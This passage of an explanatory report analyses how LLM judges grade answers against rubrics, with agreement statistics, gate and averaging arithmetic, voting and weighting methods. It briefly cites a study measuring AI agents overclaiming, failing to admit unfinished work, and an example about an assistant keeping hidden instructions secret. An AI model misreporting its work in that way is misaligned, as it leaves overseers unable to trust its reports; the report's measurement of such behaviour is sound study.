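RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues released in June 2026, has the most careful labels. It contains 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding records. Two groups of people labelled every item without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdict, and they agreed on 90.4% of the items. The team settled the rest by going back to the evidence. They then tested 18 models, using the versions of the commercial models that were available in April and May 2026. The table gives balanced accuracy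 for five of the 18.

| Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports** | **94.7** | **91.4** | **91.7** | **92.2** | **88.1** |
| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| Numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
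| **Coding records** | **86.5** | **89.4** | **85.0** | **84.3** | **71.6** |
| Requested result | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 74.0 |
| Following rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 66.8 |

The two human groups averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding records against the final labels. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as a trained annotator. The comparison favours the humans, because their labels became final wherever they agreed. The small Qwen model came close on format but fell far behind on coding records.

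Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main patterns. Judges gave full credit for partial evidence or added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In a condensed example, a criterion asked whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to hand over a secret key but cited a hidden instruction as the reason. The judge passed the response because it protected the key, although the criterion was about the instructions.

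The strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. On average, two models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding but lenient on research, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. A vote among different judges might therefore correct many errors, although other models also made most of the confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A weak judge can also make a vote less accurate. In *Autorubric*, one very poor model made a three-model vote less accurate than the best of the three alone.

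Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two judges with each other. In February and March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded reports from three research systems on 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all. They agreed on 78.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each judge passed its usual share of criteria at random. In this case c was about 0.54, so κ = (0.785 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

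| Weight of criterion | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting) | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.53 |

Judges don't consistently agree more on the criteria that carry more weight. On reports from Gemini Deep Research, kappa fell from 0.42 for the least important criteria to 0.31 for the most important. In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash passed the criterion and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it, so changing the judge alone can change a system's score.

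### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Judge | Evidence | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | o4-mini | The answer or one web page | One evaluator; a developer settled disputes | 99.0% accuracy |
| Starace and colleagues | o3-mini | Selected files and run logs | The team's own grading | 83% accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues, research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports of 7,100 tokens | Two human groups; the team settled disputes | 94.7% balanced accuracy |
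| Peng and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | Records of 49,400 tokens | Two human groups; the team settled disputes | 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Research reports | None; the judges' verdicts side by side | 78.5% agreement |

Some criteria leave more room for opinion than others. *Mind2Web 2* excludes subjective tasks, and Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. Rao and Callison-Burch kept every criterion. Their two judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report weighs a method's limitations, but on only 15% of verdicts about criteria that required a list. They disagreed most often about quantities, on 37% of verdicts, but there were only 30 of these.

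Long evidence is harder to judge. In RuVerBench, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on coding records than on research reports, and the exception was the weakest judge on both. Coding records are also harder because they contain failed attempts and later repairs, so a judge has to work out which step counts. Judges can be inaccurate on short evidence too. The chemistry answers averaged 120 words, yet the judge matched the human graders on at most 81% of verdicts.

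The balance of passes and fails can change plain accuracy even when the judge behaves the same way. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of the criteria that an answer meets and rejects 70% of those it doesn't. In RuVerBench, agents met 83% of the coding criteria, so this judge's plain accuracy would be 93%. The research reports met only 39% of theirs, so its plain accuracy on them would be 81%. Balanced accuracy is 84% in both cases, which is why Peng and colleagues use it.

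Kappa also depends on how evenly the verdicts are split. On the reports from Gemini Deep Research, the two judges agreed on 77% of core criteria and 73% of minor ones, but kappa was lower for the core criteria. Agreement expected by chance was about 67% for core criteria and 54% for minor ones, which suggests that the judges' verdicts were more lopsided on the core criteria. A low kappa can therefore result from lopsided verdicts as well as from unreliable judges.

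The reference labels matter at least as much. Two judges that are each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 79% of yes-or-no verdicts, so the 78.5% agreement in *Autorubric* is compatible with judges almost as good as those in RuVerBench. Human labels can also be wrong. For one chemistry question, the data record 13 students as failing every criterion even though they received full marks, because the graders marked those answers as a whole rather than criterion by criterion.

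Newer judges will probably do better than those of spring 2026, but existing labels may not be good enough to show it. On research reports, the best judge already matches the final labels about as well as the people who helped produce them do. If a judge disagrees with 5% of the labels, either the judge or the label may be wrong in each case. To tell which, someone has to recheck the disputed cases, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the judge.

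## How judge errors pass through gates and averages

A wrong verdict on a leaf changes an average by only that leaf's share, but a wrong verdict at a gate can remove all the credit or restore all of it. A judge that is accurate enough for a tree that only averages can therefore be too unreliable for a tree with gates.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Let a be the judge's false-fail rate, the probability that it rejects a criterion the answer meets, and suppose that its errors on different leaves are independent. An answer that meets all k critical leaves at a gate survives only if the judge accepts every one of them. The probability of this is

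(1 − a)^k

With ten critical leaves and a false-fail rate of 5%, an answer that deserves to pass does so with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. So even though the judge is right on 95% of these leaves, about 40% of such answers score zero. The table shows the share that still pass.

| False-fail rate | 5 critical leaves | 10 critical leaves | 20 critical leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
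| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

An exam has the same weakness if candidates must pass every paper. A candidate who deserves to pass all six papers, but has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck, has only a 74% chance of passing overall.

False passes don't build up this way. Let b be the false-pass rate. An answer with one critical fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and accepts the other k − 1 leaves, which has probability b × (1 − a)^(k − 1). With ten leaves and both error rates at 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.63, or about 0.03. If the answer has two critical faults, the judge must miss both, and the probability falls to about 0.002.

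A long gate therefore lets few bad answers through but rejects many good ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct and the other 50 each have one critical fault. About 30 correct answers and fewer than two faulty ones pass, so 95% of the passing answers are correct. The other 20 or so correct answers get a zero and make up 29% of all zeros. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is good than a zero is that it is bad.

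### What averaging does to the same errors

Suppose an answer truly meets a share q of its leaves and every leaf has equal weight. Its expected score under a plain average is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

With both error rates at 5%, this equals 0.05 + 0.9q. A perfect answer gets 0.95 on average, whether it is graded on ten leaves or a hundred. The number of leaves, n, affects only the standard deviation, which is √(a(1 − a)/n), or 0.07 for ten leaves and 0.02 for a hundred. If the same ten leaves form a gate with nothing else below it, a perfect answer scores either 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

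Averaging doesn't remove a consistent shift, and real differences also shrink. The formula multiplies the difference between two answers by 1 − a − b, so a real gap of 0.10 becomes 0.09. Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the scatter from gates too, but the perfect answers still lose 40% of their marks on average.

A single verdict can matter a lot. The day-trip plan with no usable return train and a wrong fare scored 0.33 in the gated tree and 0.72 in the ungated one.

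| One wrong verdict | Gated score becomes | Ungated score becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Return train passes | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Train fare passes | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Museum's opening day fails | 0 | 0.39 |
| Phone number fails | 0.17 | 0.61 |

If the judge wrongly passes the return train, the gated score rises by 0.50 and the ungated score by only 0.17. The two scores are then close, even though anyone who followed the plan would still be stranded. The gated score was better only because the judge had graded the return train correctly.

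A rubric author can estimate the expected loss from judge errors before grading anything. If errors are rare, the expected loss for a perfect answer is about the false-fail rate, a, multiplied by the sum of the drops that each leaf causes when it alone fails. In an ungated tree those drops always add up to 1, so a false-fail rate of 5% lowers the expected score by 0.05. In the gated day-trip tree they add up to 2.5, which gives an estimated loss of 0.125, close to the exact figure of 0.12. With ten critical leaves directly under the root, the sum is 10 and the estimate is 0.50, which is too high because the losses overlap but still useful as a warning.

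Removing the critical marks doesn't protect the full-success rate from judge errors. Even in a benchmark that otherwise uses averages, this rate acts as a gate over the whole tree, because an output counts as a full success only if it passes every item.

### A grader that is 99% accurate

*Mind2Web 2* found seven errors in 720 judge verdicts on 30 answers, an accuracy of 99.03%, with an average of 24 verdicts per answer. If every error failed an item that should have passed, and errors were independent, a perfect answer with 24 verdicts would get full marks with probability 0.9903^24, or about 79%. A system with a true full-success rate of 35% would then have a measured rate of about 28%. A perfect answer's chance of full marks would fall to 72% for a tree with 34 leaves, the benchmark's average, and to 3% for the largest tree, which has 357.

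These figures are probably too pessimistic. The four errors from collapsed page sections were probably false fails, but some of the other three may have been false passes. If only those four were false fails, the 79% would rise to 87%. But only leaves that an answer meets can produce a false fail, so if many of the 720 leaves were unmet, the false-fail rate on the rest was higher than these calculations assume.

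Errors may also cluster in one answer. For example, one collapsed section can hide the evidence for several leaves and cause an error on each. If seven errors each fell in a different answer, 77% of the 30 answers would have no errors. If all seven fell in the same answer, 97% would have none.

Yu and colleagues' trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right in only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. If its errors were independent, the second figure would have been about 85%. Before training, the same model was right on 71.7% of criteria and 51.9% of whole responses, compared with about 35% for independent errors. The untrained judge's errors were therefore much more clustered in the same responses, perhaps because it often called the wrong checking procedure. Because an estimate that assumes independence can be far off, a rubric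 author who has labelled answers should instead count the responses with no wrong verdicts.

### What more verdicts can buy

If three judges make independent errors at a rate of 5%, their majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

Taking the majority of three judge calls on each leaf raises the chance that a correct answer survives ten critical leaves from 0.60 to 0.93. Another method uses fewer calls by repeating only the failures and rejecting a leaf only if the second call also rejects it. A correct answer then needs about 10.5 calls, compared with about 21 for majority voting that stops once two votes agree. The drawback is that a real fault gets through if either call misses it.

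| Rule for each leaf | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Correct answer survives ten leaves | Answer with one fault gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5% | 5% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 93% | 0.7% |
| Reject only after two failures | 0.25% | 9.75% | 98% | 9.5% |

All the figures in this table assume independent errors, but the errors in repeated calls to one model are far from independent. Suppose that four percentage points of the 5% error rate are misreadings that the model makes on every call. Repeating the call can remove only the remaining point, so survival over ten leaves rises from 0.60 to at most 0.66.

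The share of judge error that is random depends on the judge and the question. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 reports eight times each on whether AI agents had admitted leaving work unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Majority voting could therefore change only about 2% of single verdicts.

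*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found much less stability. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials only 86.6% of the time. A majority of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. Three trials would have reached about 95% if every question had been equally unstable, but the instability was concentrated in a few difficult questions on which the judge kept changing its verdict. The study recommends at least 10 to 20 trials when high confidence matters, although its figures measure stability, not correctness.

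Judges from different companies also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. They measured how strongly the judges' errors correlate and converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. A majority vote of three equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 98%. If leaf verdicts behaved the same way, the probability that a correct answer passes all ten gates would rise from 0.43 with one judge to 0.50 with these three. With three independent judges, it would be 0.83.

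On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote of the same three judges was right 68.0% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more varied without making it more accurate. On the first set, a panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones by this formula, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

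Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem on a task closer to checking a citation. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%) and well below the 94% predicted for independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and took the majority of 100 people as the truth, so some of these errors are defensible readings. The comparison with independent judges still holds because the prediction allows for each item's difficulty.

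Some shared errors may come from the criterion instead of the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes 12 essay gradings in which one judge gave the lowest level although the human label was one or two levels higher. On ten of them, all five judges gave the lowest level. The criterion's text may point to that level, and the human graders may have departed from it. If so, the rubric's author should rewrite the criterion instead of adding votes.

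Voting also can't supply missing evidence. Adding more judges would not have corrected the four *Mind2Web 2* errors caused by collapsed page sections if every judge read the same saved page. For a critical leaf, getting the evidence in a second way may help more than adding another judge.

### A gate with some tolerance

Another approach is to accept that verdicts are uncertain and make the gate less severe. Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones and score each from 0 to 1. A criterion fails if it scores below 0.5 and is partly met if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1. The answer gets zero if any essential criterion fails or if two or more essential criteria are partly met. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum of its scores on all criteria, both essential and additional.

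Suppose two essential items each have a weight of 0.4 and an additional item has a weight of 0.2. If one essential item scores 0.5 and everything else scores 1, the answer gets 0.80. If both essential items score 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.60 but the answer gets zero. A gate that required full marks on every essential item would give zero in both cases.

The tolerance helps when a judge hesitates over a criterion that the answer really meets. Suppose it gives 0.5 instead of 1 on 5% of such items and never gives 0. With ten essential items, a correct answer gets past a strict gate 60% of the time. Under the tolerant rule, it survives if at most one item gets 0.5:

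0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 0.91

But the rule doesn't stop a confident false fail from closing the gate, so it doesn't help with leaves that get only yes-or-no verdicts.

Yu and colleagues designed the rule for training, where an answer's score can depend on the other answers in its batch. One part of the rule would be unsuitable for a benchmark, which needs a lasting measure of each answer. Before applying the gate, they stretch the scores within each group of answers to the same request to make small differences easier to see. If three answers score 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 on a criterion, and the pass threshold is below 0.90, the stretched scores are 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and the middle answer counts as only partly meeting the criterion. If the same happens on a second essential item, that answer gets zero, although it scored 0.95 on both. In a group where every answer scored 0.95, it would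 have received full credit for both items.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a softer gate called GEAR in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They define false credit propagation as counting credit or a penalty when the condition for it is absent. For example, an answer may earn credit for using evidence carefully when its underlying facts are wrong, or lose marks for omitting a medical warning when it gave no medical advice.

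In GEAR, a language model reads the rubric before training and draws links from parent criteria to the criteria that depend on them. The judge gives each criterion i a score p(i) between 0 and 1, which the method treats as a probability. A criterion without parents keeps its score. For any other criterion, the program computes an adjusted score

q(i) = p(i) × Π [q(j) + (1 − q(j)) × λ(j,i)]

The product runs over the parents j. The retention factor λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if the parent fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link, where the parent determines whether the criterion applies. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the total of the positive weights.

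If a criterion scores 0.8 and its only parent scores 0.1, a strong link reduces the criterion's score to 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.22, a weak link to 0.51 and an activation link to 0.08. A flat sum would count the full 0.8.

The day-trip tree can show how much softening helps. Suppose every other leaf passes and depends strongly on the leaf for the museum's opening day, which has 3 of the 9 units of weight. The table gives the plan's total score under the method for different judge scores on that leaf. The hard gate opens at 0.5.

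| Judge's score for the opening day | Hard gate | GEAR | Flat sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

If the museum is open and the judge gives 0.4 because the website is confusing, GEAR preserves almost half of the score, but it preserves very little if the judge is confidently wrong. A plan for a museum that really is closed also keeps 0.13. Softening therefore requires a judge whose scores fall when it is likely to be wrong, and the method doesn't check for this.

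### What GEAR's results show

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with each rule as the reward and tested it on health, writing and legal tasks, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the grader. The average score was 64.0 with hard gating, 66.4 with a flat sum and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, scored 64.1, 66.6 and 73.9 under the same three rules. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR-trained model in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, so the benefit isn't limited to one judge's scores.

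Two other measurements concern the rules themselves. Leakage is the average share of the total that a criterion still contributes when the judge accepts it but rejects its parent. Preservation is the share of its credit that a criterion keeps when the judge accepts both.

| Rule | Leakage | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.0922 | 1.00 |
| Hard gating | 0 | 0.19 |
| GEAR | 0.0032 | 0.27 |

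GEAR's leakage is 96.5% lower than the flat sum's, but this is weak evidence of how well ordinary prerequisites reduce leakage. Under the formula, a criterion with a single strong prerequisite keeps at least 20% of its credit, and one with a single weak prerequisite keeps at least 60%. Since only 3.5% of the leakage remains, these criteria can have caused at most about 17% of the flat sum's leakage. The rest must have come from criteria with activation links, which can remove all credit, or from criteria with several parents.

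Hard gating's preservation figure of 0.19 is surprisingly low. A gate that opens when the parent passes should keep all the credit unless another parent or an earlier criterion has failed, and 70% of the dependent criteria have only one parent. On 300 cases that people labelled, hard gating preserved only 0.23, compared with 0.65 for GEAR. The hard gating in this study may therefore be harsher than the gates in *Mind2Web 2*.

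The loss under hard gating may come mainly from turning uncertain scores into yes or no before applying the gate. A sensitivity test suggests that strict dependence wasn't the main problem. Lv and colleagues raised the retention factors to the fourth power, which reduces 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to almost nothing. This version is nearly a hard gate, but it keeps the judge's graded scores for the parents. It averaged 68.0, four points above hard gating and still above the flat sum.

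A rule can measure answers accurately and still be a poor training reward, so even a sound training result doesn't show which rule measures best. Training here relied on differences between the rewards of eight answers to the same request. Suppose a weak model meets each of ten critical requirements independently with probability 0.7. About 2.8% of its answers would pass the gate, and in about 80% of groups all eight answers would get zero. The model would learn nothing from those groups, even if every zero were correct.

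The blind comparison tested answers from differently trained models, so it doesn't show that GEAR measures quality better. A study that could show this would score the same set of answers under each rule and compare the scores with human ratings. The links can also be wrong. People who audited 180 links judged 91.7% of them valid, but the audit couldn't show how many links the model had missed.

In a simpler method, the team wrote each prerequisite into the criterion that depends on it and kept the flat sum. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 66.4 to 69.9, more than half of GEAR's improvement. A rubric author with a flat list could do the same by changing "gives the correct fare" to "names a train that runs on Sunday and gives its correct fare". But the new criterion contains two requirements, so a failure no longer shows which one the answer missed.

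### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

Averaging a judge's graded scores can also rank answers wrongly when the judge is more decisive on some criteria than on others. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal weights. On the first, the judge gives 0.95 to answers that meet it and 0.05 to answers that don't. On each of the other two, it gives 0.65 to answers that meet the criterion and 0.45 to answers that don't. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores (0.95 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.62. An answer that meets only the other two scores (0.05 + 0.65 + 0.65)/3 = 0.45, so it ranks lower even though it meets more criteria.

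*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between a judge's average scores when a criterion is met and when it is unmet the reward gain. In the example, the gains are 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Gains can also be unequal for yes-or-no verdicts, where the gain is 1 − a − b, the same factor that shrinks differences in an average. For Mistral-7B, a small judge from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts had an average gain of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some criteria had far more influence than others.

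Ranking became worse when Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by rescaling each criterion to average 1 for answers that met it and 0 for answers that didn't. The rescaling used the true labels, which a grader wouldn't normally have. The share of groups in which Mistral-7B put every answer in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

To explain the fall, they split the difference between two answers' scores into three parts:

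R(i) − R(j) = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, and it favours the answer that meets more criteria. G is the effect of unequal gains, and it can favour either answer. E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. The judge ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% when G favoured the worse one. Rescaling removes G but divides each criterion's noise by its gain. In the example, a random error of 0.1 becomes 0.11 on the first criterion and 0.50 on the other two. Unequal gains therefore act as rough weights that give less influence to criteria where the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets them.

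Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, they find the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, then move any score outside that range to the nearer centre. The table compares this clipping with other ways of using the judge's output. "Best" is the share of groups in which the top-scoring answer was truly the best, with credit split among ties.

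| Scores used | Mistral-7B: whole order | Mistral-7B: best | Qwen3.6-27B: whole order | Qwen3.6-27B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.30% | 87.05% | 84.89% | 96.16% |
| Yes or no | 31.41% | 68.07% | 62.83% | 95.04% |
| Probability of yes | 74.58% | 89.93% | 85.13% | 96.64% |
| Clipped scores | 77.22% | 90.17% | 85.37% | 97.36% |

Yes-or-no verdicts look very poor at ranking all the answers, partly because they produce many ties, which count as mistakes. With the stronger judge, they found the best answer almost as often as raw scores did, so little is lost by using them with a good judge when only the best answer is needed. Training benefits more from the finer distinctions. Clipping gave small gains here, but on a separate test set Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse with clipping than with raw scores, at 81.00% against 81.57%. The clipping range also depends on the other answers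 in the group, so clipping has the same drawback for benchmarks as the stretched scores of Yu and colleagues.

The team also tried the benchmark's official importance weights, which lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings. They conclude that importance weights are unreliable. But the ranking they treat as correct counts how many criteria each answer meets, so giving some criteria more weight should be expected to reduce agreement with it. The experiment is good evidence about judges' scores but little evidence about whether a rubric author should use weights.

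### Discounting uncertain verdicts

A grader can set weights from measured uncertainty instead of letting a judge's decisiveness set them by accident. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each criterion with six differently worded prompts. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the level of agreement helps set its weight in the average.

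The weight comes from conformal calibration, which compares a new case with labelled ones. The team had about 2,000 labelled verdicts. For each, they computed the distance between the true label, 0 or 1, and the share of prompts that returned a pass. A new verdict's distance is the share of prompts that disagree with the majority, and its weight is

(1 + number of labelled verdicts with at least that distance) / (N + 1)

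Suppose N, the number of labelled verdicts, is 2,000, and 300 of them have a distance of at least 1/6. If five of six prompts agree on a new verdict, its weight is (300 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), or about 0.15. If all six agree, the distance is 0 and the weight is always 1. So with a fairly steady and accurate judge, one dissenting prompt removes most of a verdict's influence. The program then divides the weights by their sum so they add up to 1.

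The method guarantees that the probability of a verdict being correct and getting a weight of α or less is at most α. This limits how often the grader discounts correct verdicts, if the labelled cases resemble the new ones. It doesn't limit the weight of wrong verdicts. If the judge misreads a criterion the same way under all six wordings, the wrong verdict gets full weight.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the rubric picked the answer people preferred in 80.2% of pairs on RubricBench, up from 78.0%, and in 69.8% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, up from 63.3%. Voting across the six prompts without the new weights added at most 1.5 points in 13 of 15 comparisons, so most of the benefit came from the weighting. Some of that benefit may come from breaking ties, which earn half credit in this test and are common when a few yes-or-no verdicts have equal weights.

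Discounting uncertain scores also changes what the rubric measures. If a judge's scores are steady for format but uncertain for reasoning, the total shifts towards format, regardless of which the rubric's author considers more important. The author can limit this shift by multiplying the uncertainty weight by an importance weight, or by rewriting criteria that are repeatedly discounted.

The method is less suitable for critical items. In a weighted list, a failed check with one dissenting prompt might keep only 0.15 of its normal influence, so an answer about chest pain could omit the advice to call an ambulance and lose very little of its score. A gate has no weight to reduce, but the grader can still use the disagreement by sending any disputed critical leaf to a person, or to a judge with better evidence, before deciding whether the gate opens.

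## How the combining rule changes measured quality

A score can misstate the quality of an answer even when every verdict is correct, because the combining rule determines how much each failure lowers the score. The rule can change which system ranks higher in a benchmark and what a model learns to write in training.

### Partial score against full success

OpenAI Deep Research had the highest partial score and the highest full-success rate in the 2025 results of *Mind2Web 2*, but the order of lower-ranked systems sometimes depended on which measure was used.

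| System | Partial score | Full-success rate | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| People (30 tasks only) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last column follows from the other two. If P is the partial score and F is the full-success rate, perfect answers contribute F to the average, so the unfinished ones average

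(P − F) / (1 − F)

Perplexity Deep Research has a higher partial score than Grok DeepSearch but a lower full-success rate, because it got further on the tasks it failed to finish. The gaps of 0.02 and 0.03 are about as large as the variation between runs, so the reversal could be chance. But over three attempts, Grok DeepSearch completed 36% of the tasks at least once and Perplexity Deep Research 26%, which suggests that Grok's lead in finished tasks is real. The two measures differ more clearly for the last two systems in the table. Their partial scores are equal, but Hugging Face's system completed nearly twice as many tasks, and both full-success rates varied by only about 0.01 between runs.

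Whether the partial score or the full-success rate matters more depends on how the user will use the answer. A half-right shopping list is useful to someone who will check it and fill the gaps, but someone who will order everything on it without checking needs a complete list. The choice also affects how good a system looks. *Mind2Web 2* reports that OpenAI Deep Research reached 50–70% of human performance. The low end matches the ratio of full-success rates (0.28/0.54 = 52%), and the high end matches the ratio of partial scores (0.54/0.79 = 68%).

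In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported 30.7% on this benchmark for QUEST-35B, the largest of their research agents, and said it surpassed OpenAI Deep Research. That figure is higher than the older system's full-success rate but not its partial score, so it is presumably a full-success rate. The test had also changed by then. In October 2025, the *Mind2Web 2* team revised the dates in several tasks and released all the grading scripts, including those it had kept private.

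### Distortions when every verdict is right

A weighted sum can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one. Suppose a rubric for advice about a baby's fever has one essential criterion worth 5 points and 15 minor criteria worth 1 point each. The essential criterion is that the answer says when to seek urgent care. An answer that leaves this out but meets all the minor criteria scores 15/20 = 0.75, while one that includes it and meets nine minor criteria scores 14/20 = 0.70.

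Raising the essential weight to 7 would put these two answers in the right order, but an answer with the urgent advice and only five minor points would still score below the one without the advice. Every answer that gives the advice is sure to rank above every answer that omits it only if the essential criterion outweighs the other 15 combined, and only one criterion in a rubric can have that much weight.

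Splitting a topic into more leaves can also change a ranking. Suppose a rubric for a report on a proposed bridge has two leaves on cost and two on safety. One report covers only cost and another only safety, so both score 0.5. If the rubric's author splits the two cost leaves into six, a flat list without weights gives the cost report 6/8 = 0.75 and the safety report 2/8 = 0.25. A tree that gives each topic half the weight still scores both at 0.5.

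*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on websites, can have this problem because its partial score counts every criterion equally. Like SaaSBench, it also fails any criterion whose prerequisite failed. In a task with ten criteria, failing an early criterion that three others depend on therefore lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for a criterion that no others depend on. The larger deduction may reflect how much of the task became impossible, but it also depends on how finely the task writer divided the later steps.

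A rubric can count the same thing twice even if its leaves are worded differently. Suppose a bridge report has one leaf for recommending regular inspections, one for giving an inspection schedule and one for estimating the cost. If the two inspection leaves always pass or fail together, equal weights give inspections two-thirds of the score. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, Shen and colleagues' method for splitting broad criteria, corrects for this by reducing the weight of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. A full correction would treat the two inspection leaves as one and give inspections half of the score.

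Two criteria can have correlated scores without being redundant. A model that names the right drug will usually also give the right dose, so the two leaves will be strongly correlated across sample answers. If the program reduces their weights because of this correlation, the rare answer with the right drug and a dangerous dose will score too high. Merging leaves because they test the same thing is safer than merging them because their scores agree.

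Clipping negative scores to zero can reverse a ranking of systems. Suppose one system scores −1.0 and 0.6 on two medical questions, and another scores 0.1 and 0.4. Without clipping, their averages are −0.20 and 0.25. With clipping, the first system's average rises to 0.30 and it ranks first, even though one of its answers was very harmful. A benchmark that clips scores could also publish the share of answers that scored below zero.

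Gates have the opposite fault, because they can give both an empty answer and a nearly correct answer a score of zero. The arithmetic for judge errors at a gate also applies to a system's own failures. Suppose an answer must meet ten critical requirements, and a system meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average share met | Share of answers that pass the gate |
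|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 60% |

Moving from 80% to 95% is a modest improvement on each requirement, but it raises the gated score more than fivefold. Someone who saw only that score might think the system had gained a new ability. The average also misleads, because 0.80 sounds nearly finished when only one answer in nine is usable.

The two rules can also rank two systems in opposite orders. A system that gives perfect answers half the time and empty ones otherwise scores 0.5 under either rule. A system that always misses one of the ten requirements scores 0.9 under averaging and 0 under the gate. The second system is more useful if the user can easily spot and fix the fault, such as a lamp in the wrong colour, but not if the fault is hidden, such as a wardrobe too tall for the room.

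### What a model learns from a weighted sum

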